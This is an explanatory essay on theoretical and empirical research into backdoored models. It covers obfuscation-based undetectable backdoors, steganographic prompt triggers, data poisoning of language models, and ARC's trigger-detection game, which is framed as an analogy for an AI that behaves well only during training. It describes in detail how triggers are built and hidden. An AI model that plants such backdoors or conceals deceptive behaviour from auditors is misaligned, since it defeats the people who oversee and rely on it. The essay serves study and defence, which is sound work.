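In the first statement, the formula can depend on the algorithm. But the firm has to deliver its model before it knows which algorithm the auditor will run, and any formula is easy for some algorithm. For example, 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, and for each one there is a trivial algorithm that tries only that assignment. If the formula has a solution, at least one of these algorithms finds it immediately.

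The firm therefore needs randomly drawn puzzles that are hard on average, and nobody has shown that satisfiability provides them. A pseudorandom generator does, because its definition requires security against every efficient algorithm when the seed is random.

### Why no efficient auditor can find the branch

Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256, as in the serial-number example. The firm draws a random seed k and computes s = G(k). It splits the digits of the input into three parts: w, the leading digits of all the coordinates, and u and σ, which share the trailing digits. If C is the clean circuit and c is the output the firm wants, the backdoored circuit is

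C̃(w, u, σ) = c if G(u) = s and σ is a valid signature on w, and C(w) otherwise.

The proof uses an intermediate circuit, Cᵣ, which has the same branch but compares G(u) with a truly random 256-bit string r.

The first comparison is between C and Cᵣ. As with the random serial numbers, the chance that some seed produces r is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. If no seed does, G(u) = r is false for every u, so the branch never runs. Cᵣ then gives the same output as C on every input, as iO requires, and after padding, no efficient auditor can tell their obfuscations apart.

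Cᵣ and C̃ differ only in the stored string. An efficient auditor who could distinguish their obfuscations could also tell G's outputs from random strings, by the same reduction as in the serial-number example.

An auditor who could tell clean models from backdoored ones with a 10% advantage would have an advantage of about 5% or more in at least one of these two comparisons, and so would have broken either the obfuscator or the generator.

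Unlike in the serial-number example, honest models don't have to contain a comparison with a random string, because obfuscation makes a model with no branch indistinguishable from one whose branch can never run.

Even an auditor who has C, the original, unobfuscated network, can't tell whether the released version has a branch. If they also had the random numbers that the obfuscator used, they could check by rerunning it on C and comparing the output with the released file. But a firm that gives an auditor both can't keep its network secret from them.

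### Signatures and the full theorem

If the backdoor used only the generator, it would be replicable, because every trigger contains the same seed. The signature prevents this by tying each trigger to one particular w, as in the 2022 construction.

Kalavasis and colleagues write that this protection depends on obfuscation, because without it someone reading the network could see the secret signing key. However, the branch they define contains only the verification key, so the signature would stop anyone without the signing key from using the backdoor, even in a readable network. Obfuscation is needed only to hide the branch.

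Their main theorem assumes that one-way functions and efficient iO exist. Take any trained network that stretches distances by at most some factor L, any target output c, and any ε > 0. Then there is a backdoor with these properties:

- Planting it takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit and the security parameters, and in the logarithms of L and 1/ε.
- No efficient auditor with all the weights can tell the backdoored network from the honestly obfuscated one.
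- It is non-replicable.
- Activating it changes each coordinate of the input by at most ε and brings the output to within ε of c.

(A variant for language models replaces the fixed output c with a second, malicious model.)

The small change to the input is possible only if the input has spare digits. If the first 10 binary digits of each coordinate stay fixed, no coordinate changes by more than about 0.001, but the remaining digits have to hold the seed and the signature. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature take 640 bits, which would fit into a 784-pixel picture at one extra digit per pixel. The published proof instead reserves space for all 640 bits in every coordinate, although computers usually store a number in 64 bits or fewer.

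### Why would an honest firm obfuscate its models?

The theorem covers only comparisons between obfuscated models. It doesn't apply to a model released without obfuscation, because a network built from an obfuscated circuit looks nothing like one produced directly by training. The 2022 remark that iO isn't enough therefore still holds for ordinary training.

Kalavasis and colleagues give two reasons why a firm might obfuscate its model. One is to protect trade secrets, since a competitor with the weights can study the design or reuse parts of the network for other tasks. Software companies already guard against this by distributing programs as machine code without the source, as Microsoft does with Office. A firm that could obfuscate its model well enough could let customers run it on their own computers, which would also save the firm the cost of answering their queries.

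The other reason is privacy. Attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model's weights, and the data may include customers' personal information. Kalavasis and colleagues expect obfuscation to limit such attackers to roughly what they could learn by querying the model. They acknowledge that obfuscation doesn't stop the attacks that need only queries.

Both reasons require more protection than iO guarantees. A file that reveals no more than query access would meet the virtual black-box standard, which is impossible to achieve in general. An obfuscator that satisfies iO might still expose a trade secret or a customer's record. A firm that adopted iO for these reasons would be hoping that its particular obfuscator hides such information in its particular network.

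The firm could keep its weights secret more simply by running the model on its own servers and selling access to it. A dishonest firm wouldn't need obfuscation then either, because the signature backdoor of 2022 is already undetectable to anyone who can only submit queries. The new theorem matters when a buyer insists on receiving the weights but accepts them in obfuscated form, which doesn't help a buyer who wants to inspect them.

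An auditor can therefore refuse every obfuscated model. How much they would lose by doing so depends on whether firms can produce useful obfuscated models.

### What iO costs

For years, it was unclear whether iO could exist. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* showed how to build it from four well-studied hardness assumptions. One is the hardness of Learning With Errors, and another concerns the Diffie–Hellman problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. Researchers have since looked for versions based only on lattices, but Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report that all current candidates rely on new assumptions, many of which are known to be false.

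The theorem needs only an obfuscator that runs in polynomial time, which can still be very long. At a cryptography conference in 2014, a team announced an implementation that took about seven hours on a 32-core machine to obfuscate a check for a single 16-bit password. The obfuscated program took up 31 GB, and each evaluation took about three hours. The team aimed for only 52 bits of security, far below the 128 bits usual today. *Bad directions in cryptographic hash functions* (Bernstein, Hülsing and colleagues, 2015) reproduces the announcement.

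The most recent measured figures come from Machina iO, a research team at the Ethereum Foundation. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take the team more than six hours and produce a 50 GB file. A 4-bit function has only 16 possible inputs, so a 16-line table would describe it completely.

Even that prototype may not have performed full obfuscation. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) listed the gaps in the team's code as of mid-2025. The code encrypted a single built-in key instead of the whole circuit, left out one step of the construction, and used a component that the team had found it couldn't prove secure. Suegami also warned that the chosen parameters might be too optimistic.

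Estimates for a complete version are far worse. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) start from functional encryption, in which a special key reveals the output of one function on encrypted data and nothing else. They make the step that turns this into iO at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster. In their estimates, as revised in June 2026, that step now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the time needed to evaluate an obfuscated program, and nearly all the rest is spent on decryption. If the improved step took a billionth of a second, the whole evaluation would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, or about 30 million billion years.

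The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026 and described this as the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table. A classifier for 784-pixel pictures with 8 bits per pixel takes 6,272 input bits. If its first layer computes 256 weighted sums of all the pixels, that layer alone needs about 200,000 multiplications, each requiring a few hundred gates. The circuit would have tens of millions of gates before padding. Step 4 would then copy the obfuscated circuit 1,569 times.

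Other research has reduced how fast the overhead grows with program size, and the best schemes now produce an obfuscated circuit whose size is nearly proportional to the original's. Muraleedharan and colleagues, who need iO for a signature scheme that runs on a quantum computer, still found this overhead too large and implemented their scheme without obfuscation.

Special hardware can make obfuscation easier. In *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) store a secret key in a tamper-proof chip and report very small overheads. They demonstrated the method on C-17, a standard test circuit with six gates. But a buyer who needs a sealed chip to run the model doesn't have the full access that weight-access theorems assume, and can reject the chip for the same reason they could reject the obfuscated file.

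For now, no firm can follow the honest procedure for a useful network, so a buyer loses nothing by rejecting every model that claims to come from it. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and suggest looking at heuristic obfuscation, which software companies already use, as a practical substitute. It is fast enough for real programs, but it comes with no proof that obfuscations of two equivalent programs are indistinguishable, a property the undetectability theorem requires.

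## What has been shown for language models

Kalavasis and colleagues also give a version of their obfuscated classifier construction for language models. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. In their construction, the firm releases a model that contains two language models, one honest and one malicious. The honest one answers ordinary prompts, but when a prompt contains the backdoor key, the malicious one produces all of the output. The key holder can therefore use a whole alternative model rather than only change one label.

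The classifier's trigger was in the trailing digits of its inputs. Text has no such digits, and changing even one token changes a word, so Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another.

### A trigger hidden in the wording

They define a steganographic function as a pair of procedures. The first, σ, takes a prompt x and a secret code m, which is a string of bits, and returns an altered prompt. The second, σ⁻¹, reads the code back:

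σ⁻¹(σ(x, m)) = m, for every prompt x and every code m.

In one illustration, the sender and receiver share a list of words with a common misspelling for each. The correct spelling stands for 0 and the misspelling for 1. If the list includes "receive", "separate" and "tomorrow", the prompt "Did you recieve the separate invoice for tommorow?" carries the code 101.

As in the classifier, the firm draws a random seed k and stores s = G(k), where G is a pseudorandom generator. If f is the honest model and f̂ the malicious one, the backdoored model answers a prompt t with

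f̃(t) = f̂(t) if G(σ⁻¹(t)) = s, and f(t) otherwise.

To activate the backdoor, the key holder replaces t with σ(t, k). The firm obfuscates the whole model before releasing it, and the proof that no efficient auditor can find the branch is the same as for classifiers. Because tokens are already discrete, the network doesn't need shifted copies of its input, which makes one step simpler. But honest firms would have to do more, because the padding in every honest model would have to leave enough room for a second language model.

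### What the theorem leaves unbuilt

The theorem assumes both efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and a steganographic function, which Kalavasis and colleagues say is beyond the scope of their paper.

Their definition requires only that the code can be read back from this function's output. A function that replaces the user's prompt with 128 tokens, "yes" for each 1 and "no" for each 0, would meet this requirement. The theorem therefore guarantees that the backdoor is hidden in the model, but the trigger may be obvious in the prompt.

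Research on steganography usually sets a higher standard. Under the definition used in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), a scheme is secure if text with a hidden message is computationally indistinguishable from text that a language model generates normally. Even a scheme that meets this standard might not suit the key holder, because the language model generates the text that carries the message, while the key holder needs to hide the code in a particular request without changing its meaning.

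The typo scheme keeps the prompt's meaning but is easy to notice, because a 128-bit seed needs 128 words from the list, and on average 64 of them would be misspelled. Kalavasis and colleagues also note that a second language model could correct the typos before the prompt reaches the first, though they expect that a modified attack could get around this.

The work on language models also leaves non-replicability open. In the classifier, inserting the signature doesn't change the digits it signs. In a prompt, the same words carry both the request and the hidden code, so inserting a signature changes the text it signs. If the code is hidden in typos, the firm could sign the corrected text, but a steganographic function doesn't have to provide such a version. The construction therefore omits the signature, and a customer who buys one trigger could copy its pattern of correct and misspelled words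 into another prompt.

In the version published at NeurIPS 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues still assume that the steganographic function exists, and ask whether a tool weaker than indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would be enough.

Researchers have also written a cryptographic check directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, according to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026).

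### Six routes into a model

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the training or edits the finished model. Many real attackers could do neither, but could slip examples into the training data, which is called poisoning. In a simple example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a developer trains a model to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. The trained model answers correctly when the phrase is absent and agrees with whatever the user suggests when it is present.

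Kaneko asks whether poisoning could install a backdoor with the kind of protection that cryptography provides. The question concerns the *trigger rule*, the function V that gives 1 for triggers and 0 for all other inputs. (Kaneko calls it the verifier.) Information about this rule can reach a model by six routes:

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned data | The changed answers after "Quartz ledger:" |
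| Optimised training inputs | Training texts that the attacker composes with the help of a secret key |
| Training randomness | The random-feature backdoors of 2022 |
| Weights | The signature check of 2022 |
| The prompt | A key in the standing instructions that precede every conversation |
| An outside service | A remote server that checks signatures for the model |

Kaneko proves that labels and the prompt can't provide cryptographic protection. The proof excludes models that consult an outside service, because defending those means controlling network connections. Kaneko writes that every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route other than labels.

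### Installing a rule means learning it

The proof covers training procedures that depend on V only through a set of labelled examples (x, V(x)), where each input x is drawn independently from some distribution D. The attacker may choose D and run the training, but the architecture, initial weights and random numbers must not depend on V. The defender knows everything about the procedure except V.

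Installation succeeds if, on fresh inputs from D, the model fails to misbehave on at most a fraction ε₁ of the triggers and misbehaves on at most a fraction ε₀ of the other inputs. Both conditions are needed, because a model that misbehaves on every input would meet the first without distinguishing triggers from other inputs.

Suppose the attacker used m labelled examples. A defender who also has m labelled examples from D can rebuild the rule as follows:

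1. Run the attacker's training procedure on these examples. This produces a second backdoored model.
2. To classify a new input, give it to this model.
3. If the backdoor fires, call the input a trigger. Otherwise, call it ordinary.

The training procedure had no information about V except the labels, so it works as well for the defender as it did for the attacker. The rebuilt rule is wrong with probability

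ε₁ × Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ × Pr[V(x) = 0].

Suppose half of all inputs are triggers, and the model misses 5% of them and misfires on 2% of the other inputs. The defender's rebuilt rule is then wrong 3.5% of the time, and it has the same miss and misfire rates as the model. The separate rates matter when triggers are rare, because a rule that labels every input "ordinary" would then have a small overall error while missing every trigger.

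A rule would be cryptographically protected if an efficient attacker could install it from a reasonable number of examples, but no efficient defender could predict it with a small error from any number of examples up to some fixed power of the security parameter. The three steps show that this is impossible, because the defender can rebuild any rule that can be learned efficiently from examples, and poisoned labels can't teach the model any other rule.

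The argument also covers preference data, in which people or programs mark the better of two answers, provided the attacker can compute this data efficiently from labelled examples. Adding a secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the model's standing instructions, a defender with full access can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same proof applies.

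A small number of poisoned training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

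But the defender in the proof has to repeat the attacker's training, which for that model means processing 260 billion tokens. This would be unnecessary for finding a fixed phrase, since anyone with the 250 documents could see what they had in common. For a subtler rule that entered during the main training run, the procedure could be "efficient" in the cryptographic sense and still require too much computation to be practical. Repeating a short round of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller data set, takes much less computation.

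### Two secret rules, four models

Kaneko tested the result by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to output a fixed hostile sentence whenever the input was a trigger. The defender received the same number of labelled examples and trained another copy of the original model to output "yes" if an input was a trigger and "no" otherwise. This defender doesn't repeat the attacker's training, so the experiments test a question the proof doesn't settle.

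In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and divided the total by 1,024. If the remainder was 512 or more, the input was a trigger.

If the input is 700, 15 and 300 and the secret weights are 5, 900 and 33, the weighted total is 26,900 and the remainder is 276, so the input isn't a trigger. Changing the last input number to 308 raises the remainder to 540, so the input becomes a trigger.

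Kaneko compared two versions of this rule. In the sparse version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 weights were random. The table shows accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. For the attacker, accuracy is the average of the share of triggers that set off the backdoor and the share of other inputs that didn't. Guessing would score 50%.

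| Model | Sparse: attacker | Sparse: defender | Dense: attacker | Dense: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

For the sparse rule, the attacker and defender both became more accurate as the number of triggers increased. With 10 triggers, both were close to guessing. With 1,000, the attacker's accuracy ranged from 68% to 83% and the defender's from 67% to 79%.

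For the dense rule, neither side did better than guessing, however many examples they had. The attacker's models learned to separate the triggers they had trained on from the other training inputs with 82% to 87% accuracy, but they had memorised examples without finding the rule. Llama-3-8B, for instance, produced the hostile sentence on 30% of new triggers and 30% of new non-triggers.

The defender could have done far better on the sparse rule with a short program than with a language model. Checking each of the 16 positions against the labels would almost certainly find the right one from 20 examples. The proof guarantees only that the defender needs no more examples than the attacker, but a defender who can guess the general form of the rule may need far fewer.

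### Hard for whom?

The dense rule is a small instance of Learning With Rounding, which is related to the Learning With Errors problem behind the random-feature backdoors. Learning With Rounding is believed to be hard for every efficient algorithm at cryptographic sizes. Kaneko says that with only 16 numbers, the relevant difficulty is the difficulty for gradient-based training.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2017) explains this difficulty. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the error. If the target is one of a huge number of rules that barely correlate with each other, this direction is almost the same whichever rule is correct, so the steps carry almost no information about it. An example is parity, where the target is whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd or even.

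Other methods can still learn parity. Linear algebra easily recovers the rule from exact examples, so a customer could use it to break the checksum backdoor of 2022. Abbe and Sandon (2020) add in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that uninformative gradients don't by themselves prove that gradient descent must fail, because a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity rule from gradients on random inputs.

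The dense-rule results therefore show only that ordinary fine-tuning failed for both the attacker and the defender. A defender using a different algorithm might still recover a rule of this size. This would not contradict Kaneko's proof, which shows that a defender can rebuild any rule an attacker can install, but not the converse.

### How many examples each side needs

In the second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained every string in a secret set. The set had between one and ten strings, and many non-triggers contained some but not all of them. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reduce its error to 5%, trying 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000.

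The median number of examples the attacker needed was either equal to the defender's or one step lower. One step is roughly a factor of three, so the defender could have needed up to several times as many examples without the test showing a larger gap. Kaneko attributes the difference to the yes-or-no format, since a defender who repeated the attacker's training would get the same results.

Kaneko then tested a defender who had no correct labels. Piccolo, a published tool, searched the backdoored model for strings that might belong to the trigger. The defender used these strings to compose likely triggers, mixed them with ordinary inputs, and labelled each input by checking whether the backdoored model produced the hostile sentence. With one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more examples. With nine,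 some runs failed to reach the target within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

This is the most realistic of the tests, but the defender already knew what the backdoor would make the model say. Piccolo searched for strings that made that hostile sentence more likely. An auditor who receives an unfamiliar model usually doesn't know what sentence to look for.

The third experiment used three attacks from earlier research. Hidden Killer is triggered by a particular sentence structure, StyleBkd by a writing style, and BITE by a statistical pattern across many words. The figures are averages over the four models, again with 10,000 triggers.

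| Attack | Fires on triggers | Fires on other inputs | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | 84% | 12% | 86% | 84% |
| StyleBkd | 76% | 18% | 79% | 80% |
| BITE | 89% | 9% | 90% | 88% |

Researchers designed these attacks to evade particular detectors, but this gave the attacker almost no advantage once the defender had labelled examples. The backdoors also misfired often. If ordinary prompts set them off at the same rates, ten prompts would be more likely than not to expose even the most precise of the three.

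### A defender without triggers

The main limitation of Kaneko's result is that the defender starts with labelled triggers. Someone who knows what the misbehaviour looks like can label any input by running the model on it, but may never come across a trigger. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get triggers by trying to provoke bad behaviour or by investigating past attacks.

Sampling text from a backdoored model may not reveal its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that when a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter generated 512 texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

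Reconstructing a rule is also different from detecting that a model has one. Suppose an attacker poisons the training data with a long random phrase. A defender who has a few inputs that trigger the backdoor can identify the phrase immediately, because it is all they have in common. An auditor who has no such inputs and can only query the model would have to guess the phrase, which is as hopeless as guessing the bank's 128-bit password. Kaneko's proof is compatible with both situations, and it doesn't establish whether an auditor who reads the weights could find the phrase.

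A defender who rebuilds a trigger rule can't always use it to make triggers. If poisoned examples could teach a model to check digital signatures, a defender who rebuilt the check could recognise triggers but couldn't make them, as with the signature backdoor of 2022. Kaneko's result rules out a trigger rule that the attacker can install through labels and the defender can't learn, but it doesn't rule out one that the defender can learn but only the attacker can use to make triggers.

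The proof applies most directly to outsiders who can only contribute training data with false labels. The dishonest firm in the bank example can tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights. An outsider might also use a secret key to compose training inputs, which the proof doesn't cover. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection this way, but it is an open question whether one could.

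## Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Kaneko's defender starts with a set of known triggers. A bank that has just bought a loan classifier has none, but it can ask the narrower question of whether each application that arrives is a trigger. Working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues turned that question into a game between an attacker and a defender, and proved which side wins for several kinds of function. ARC treats the game as a simplified model of an AI that behaves well only during training.

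### The game

The game is about a class F of functions that take n bits and answer 0 or 1. F might contain all decision trees up to some size, or all networks with a given architecture. A number ε limits the share of inputs that the backdoor may change. A round goes like this:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D and shows it to the attacker.
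3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give x* the opposite label to f, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input from D. On tails, the defender receives f* and x*.
5. The defender says which of the two happened.

The defender has access to the weights and can draw more inputs from D, but never sees both f and f*. Random guessing wins half the time. A class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

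The bank's password backdoor fits this game if the last 128 bits of an application are random. The attacker uses the last 128 bits of the application that the referee drew as the password, and builds a model that changes its answer only for applications ending in those bits, which are at most one in 2¹²⁸.

Because x* comes from the same distribution as every other input, it doesn't look unusual by itself. The defender has to find something odd in how this function behaves on x*.

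### Why the trigger must be random

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that an attacker who could choose the trigger would win easily. The attacker could take two functions that almost always agree and pick an input on which they disagree, and nothing would then show which function was the original.

Drawing x* at random isn't enough if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with *indicator functions*, each of which returns 1 on one input and 0 on every other. With 20-bit inputs, there are about a million of these functions. Suppose D is uniform and the attacker already knows x*. The attacker chooses f to be the function that returns 1 on x*, and f* to be the function that returns 1 on a random input b. The two functions disagree only on x* and b, which are two inputs out of about a million.

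On heads, the defender receives a function whose single 1 is in a random place, together with an unrelated random input. On tails, the defender receives exactly the same kind of pair, because b is unrelated to x*. Therefore no method can do better than guessing, however long it runs. The attacker made the "backdoored" function by removing a special case that the original function already had, so the backdoored function contains no trace of the trigger.

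In the real game, the attacker must commit to f first. Suppose f returns 1 only on input a. The referee's x* almost certainly differs from a, so f returns 0 on x* and f* must return 1. The only indicator function that does so is the one for x*. The defender can therefore run the function on the input it received and call the input a trigger if the result is 1. This method errs about once in a million rounds.

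*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) defines a related game with the restrictions reversed, so that the attacker may choose the inputs but not the distribution. Neither definition is stricter in every respect, so a proof for one game doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### With unlimited computing power

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the functions in F are. The usual measure of this is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "approve if the income is at least t" have dimension 1. A suitable t can approve or refuse any single applicant, but no t approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. Rules that approve every income within some range have dimension 2, because they can label two applicants in all four ways but can't approve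 the richest and poorest of three while refusing the one in between. According to ARC, the dimension for neural networks is similar to the number of parameters.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost always if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, and only then. More exactly, some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. (Neither figure applies below one half, which guessing achieves.)

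Defence fails when ε is near 1/d. Suppose d is 100, so some set of 100 inputs can receive every possible labelling. The attacker makes D uniform over these inputs and picks f by tossing a fair coin for each label. After seeing x*, the attacker flips its label, which changes the output on one input in 100. The new labels have the same distribution as the original ones, so the defender cannot use them to detect the backdoor.

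When ε is much smaller, the defender can use the following method:

1. Draw some inputs from D and label them with the function received.
2. Give these examples to a learning algorithm and have it predict the label of the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh examples.
4. If most of the predictions differ from the function's own answer, call the input a trigger.

A small enough sample will usually miss every input that the backdoor changed. Its labels then all agree with f, so the algorithm predicts the answer f would have given. On the trigger, f* gives the opposite answer, and the vote exposes it. The proof relies on the random choice of x*, which plays no part in the choice of f, so f's answer on x* is as easy to predict as its answer on any other input from D. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input that the algorithm gets wrong.

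Larger samples make the predictions more accurate but are more likely to include a changed input. With d = 100 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, the proof uses samples of 200,000 inputs, so each sample has at most a 20% chance of including a changed one. Given a clean sample, an algorithm that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 mispredicts a random input at most 0.05% of the time. With 2,000 votes, the contaminated samples have less than a 0.005% chance of deciding the outcome.

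Voting doesn't remove the 0.05% error in the same way, because the algorithm might get a hard input wrong every time. The proof accounts for this and gives a false alarm rate of at most 0.1% and a miss rate of about 0.2%, so the defender wins at least 99.8% of rounds. If the backdoor changed one input in 10,000 instead, the guarantee would fall to 85%.

A backdoor with a 128-bit password affects so few inputs that the condition on ε holds even for a model with trillions of parameters. The obstacle is the 1994 algorithm's exponential running time.

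Christiano and colleagues also give a method that doesn't relearn the function. The defender picks a random function h from F, strongly favouring those close to the function received, and flags the input if the two give it different labels. The probability of picking h is proportional to e^(−m × disagreement), where the disagreement is the share of inputs on which h and the received function differ. With m = 100,000, a backdoor that changes the function's output on one input in a million changes the probability of picking any given h by a factor of at most 1.22. So if functions picked around the clean function f mislabel some input 1% of the time, functions picked around the backdoored function f* mislabel it at most 1.22% of the time, even if that input is the trigger.

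The guarantee for this method is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues think it may suit real networks better, because a defender could approximate it by adding random noise to the weights, which takes much less compute than training new models.

### When the defender has to be fast

A class is *efficiently defendable* if an efficient method wins with any desired confidence, provided ε is below some fixed polynomial fraction. Similarly, in learning theory, a class is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if an efficient algorithm can take random examples, drawn from any distribution and labelled by any function in the class, and almost always produce a rule with small error.

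Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can train the voting models with the efficient learner. For 99% confidence, the proof requires 922 votes, each from a separately trained model. A bank could reuse these models for later applications, since their training doesn't depend on the suspect application.

The argument depends only on f being learnable. The attacker could hide the change in any program, even an obfuscated one, and the vote would still work, because the defender only has to run the program, not understand it. The undetectability theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues is consistent with this because their auditor has no suspicious input to examine.

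The main weakness in practice is the learner's accuracy. If the retrained models disagree with the original on 5% of ordinary applications, the bank will flag about one honest customer in twenty.

Christiano and colleagues prove that defence doesn't always require learning. Their proof uses the *random-oracle model*, an idealised setting in which every program can look up entries in an enormous shared table of random bits. Each function in their class has a key K and, given an input x, returns the table's entry for K and x. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker who has committed to one can't find another that nearly matches it. The defender can therefore win by always answering "no trigger", even though learning the functions would require predicting random bits.

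This defender wins only because the attacker cannot plant a backdoor. In a less trivial version, each function also stores one exception, which is an input and the answer to give there. The attacker can now always plant a backdoor by storing x* as the exception, but the defender can read the exception and compare it with the input. The class is still impossible to learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that ordinary cryptographic functions could replace the random table. They haven't proved it, because two keys might happen to give nearly the same function.

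### Circuits that defeat every efficient defender

If F contains all polynomial-size circuits, and one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing at recognising a trigger. The attacker needs a function whose correct answers nobody can predict and a way to change one of those answers undetectably.

A *pseudorandom function* supplies the unpredictable answers. It has a short secret key K, and without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its answers from coin tosses. C_K(x) is its one-bit answer on x. The proof needs a version that the key's owner can *puncture* at x* by making a reduced key that computes every answer except C_K(x*). The missing answer still looks like a coin toss to anyone who holds only the reduced key.

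A pseudorandom generator G that doubles the length of a string is enough to build a pseudorandom function with key K. The construction places K at the top of a binary tree. It applies G to the string at each node, then gives one half of the result to the left child and the other half to the right child. The bits of the input choose a path down the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and the function outputs the first bit of the string at the end of that path.

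To puncture a function of three bits at 101, the owner hands over the strings at nodes 0, 11 and 100, which branch off the path to 101. Anyone with these strings can compute the function on the other seven inputs. The string at 101 stays hidden because one half of G's output doesn't help predict the other half.

The attacker makes D uniform, picks a random K and obfuscates C_K to get f. After seeing x*, the attacker writes a second program that outputs a stored bit, the opposite of C_K(x*), on x* and uses the reduced key on every other input. Obfuscating this program gives f*, which differs from f only on x*, one of 2ⁿ inputs.

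The proof compares both with a third function, f̃, which the attacker never uses. It is the same as f* except that it stores the correct bit, C_K(x*).

- **f and f̃** give the same answer on every input. Once the programs have the same size, iO guarantees that no efficient defender can tell them apart, even one who knows x*.
- **f̃ and f*** differ only in the stored bit. Suppose a defender could tell them apart. Someone with the reduced key and a bit that might or might not be C_K(x*) could store that bit in the program, obfuscate it and ask the defender. The verdict would help them recognise the missing answer, which puncturing makes infeasible.

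So no efficient defender can tell f with x* from f* with x*. On heads, the defender gets f with a fresh random input instead of x*, but this makes no difference. The attacker chose f before the referee drew x*, so x* is also a random input independent of f.

Obfuscation hides the edit, but the proof also depends on f being unpredictable. Since f's answers look random, the wrong answer on x* is as plausible as the right one. A bank usually has some idea of which loans a sensible model would approve, and the theorem doesn't cover a defender who can use that knowledge.

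iO requires so much computation that this construction is as impractical as the obfuscated classifiers. ARC notes that a *private* puncturable pseudorandom function, whose reduced key also hides which answer is missing, might be enough on its own. Cryptographers can build such functions from Learning With Errors, so the impossibility result may not require iO.

### Reading the depth of a decision tree

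For some functions, the defender can spot a trigger by watching how the model computes its output. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, which checks one input bit at a time and uses each bit's value to choose which bit to check next, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output.

Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and every tree in the class has at most 1,000 leaves. The defender runs the tree once on the suspicious input and counts how many different bits it reads. If the count is 17 or more, the defender calls the input a trigger. With this method, the defender wins at least 99% of the time against any backdoor that changes the tree's output on fewer than one input in 10 billion.

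False alarms are rare because few inputs reach that depth. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 17 with probability 2⁻¹⁷, less than 1 in 100,000. Even 1,000 such leaves would together receive less than 1% of inputs.

The trigger x* must reach a deep leaf in the backdoored tree because the backdoor can change the answer on only a tiny fraction of inputs. The original and backdoored trees give opposite answers on x*. They also disagree on every input that matches x* on all the bits either tree reads when given x*, because those inputs reach the same two leaves. If the two trees read k different bits in total on x*, the backdoor changes the answer on at least a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. To keep that fraction below one in 10 billion, k must be at least 34. Since x* is random, the original tree almost certainly reads 16 bits or fewer. The backdoored tree must then read at least 18, which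 the defender will notice.

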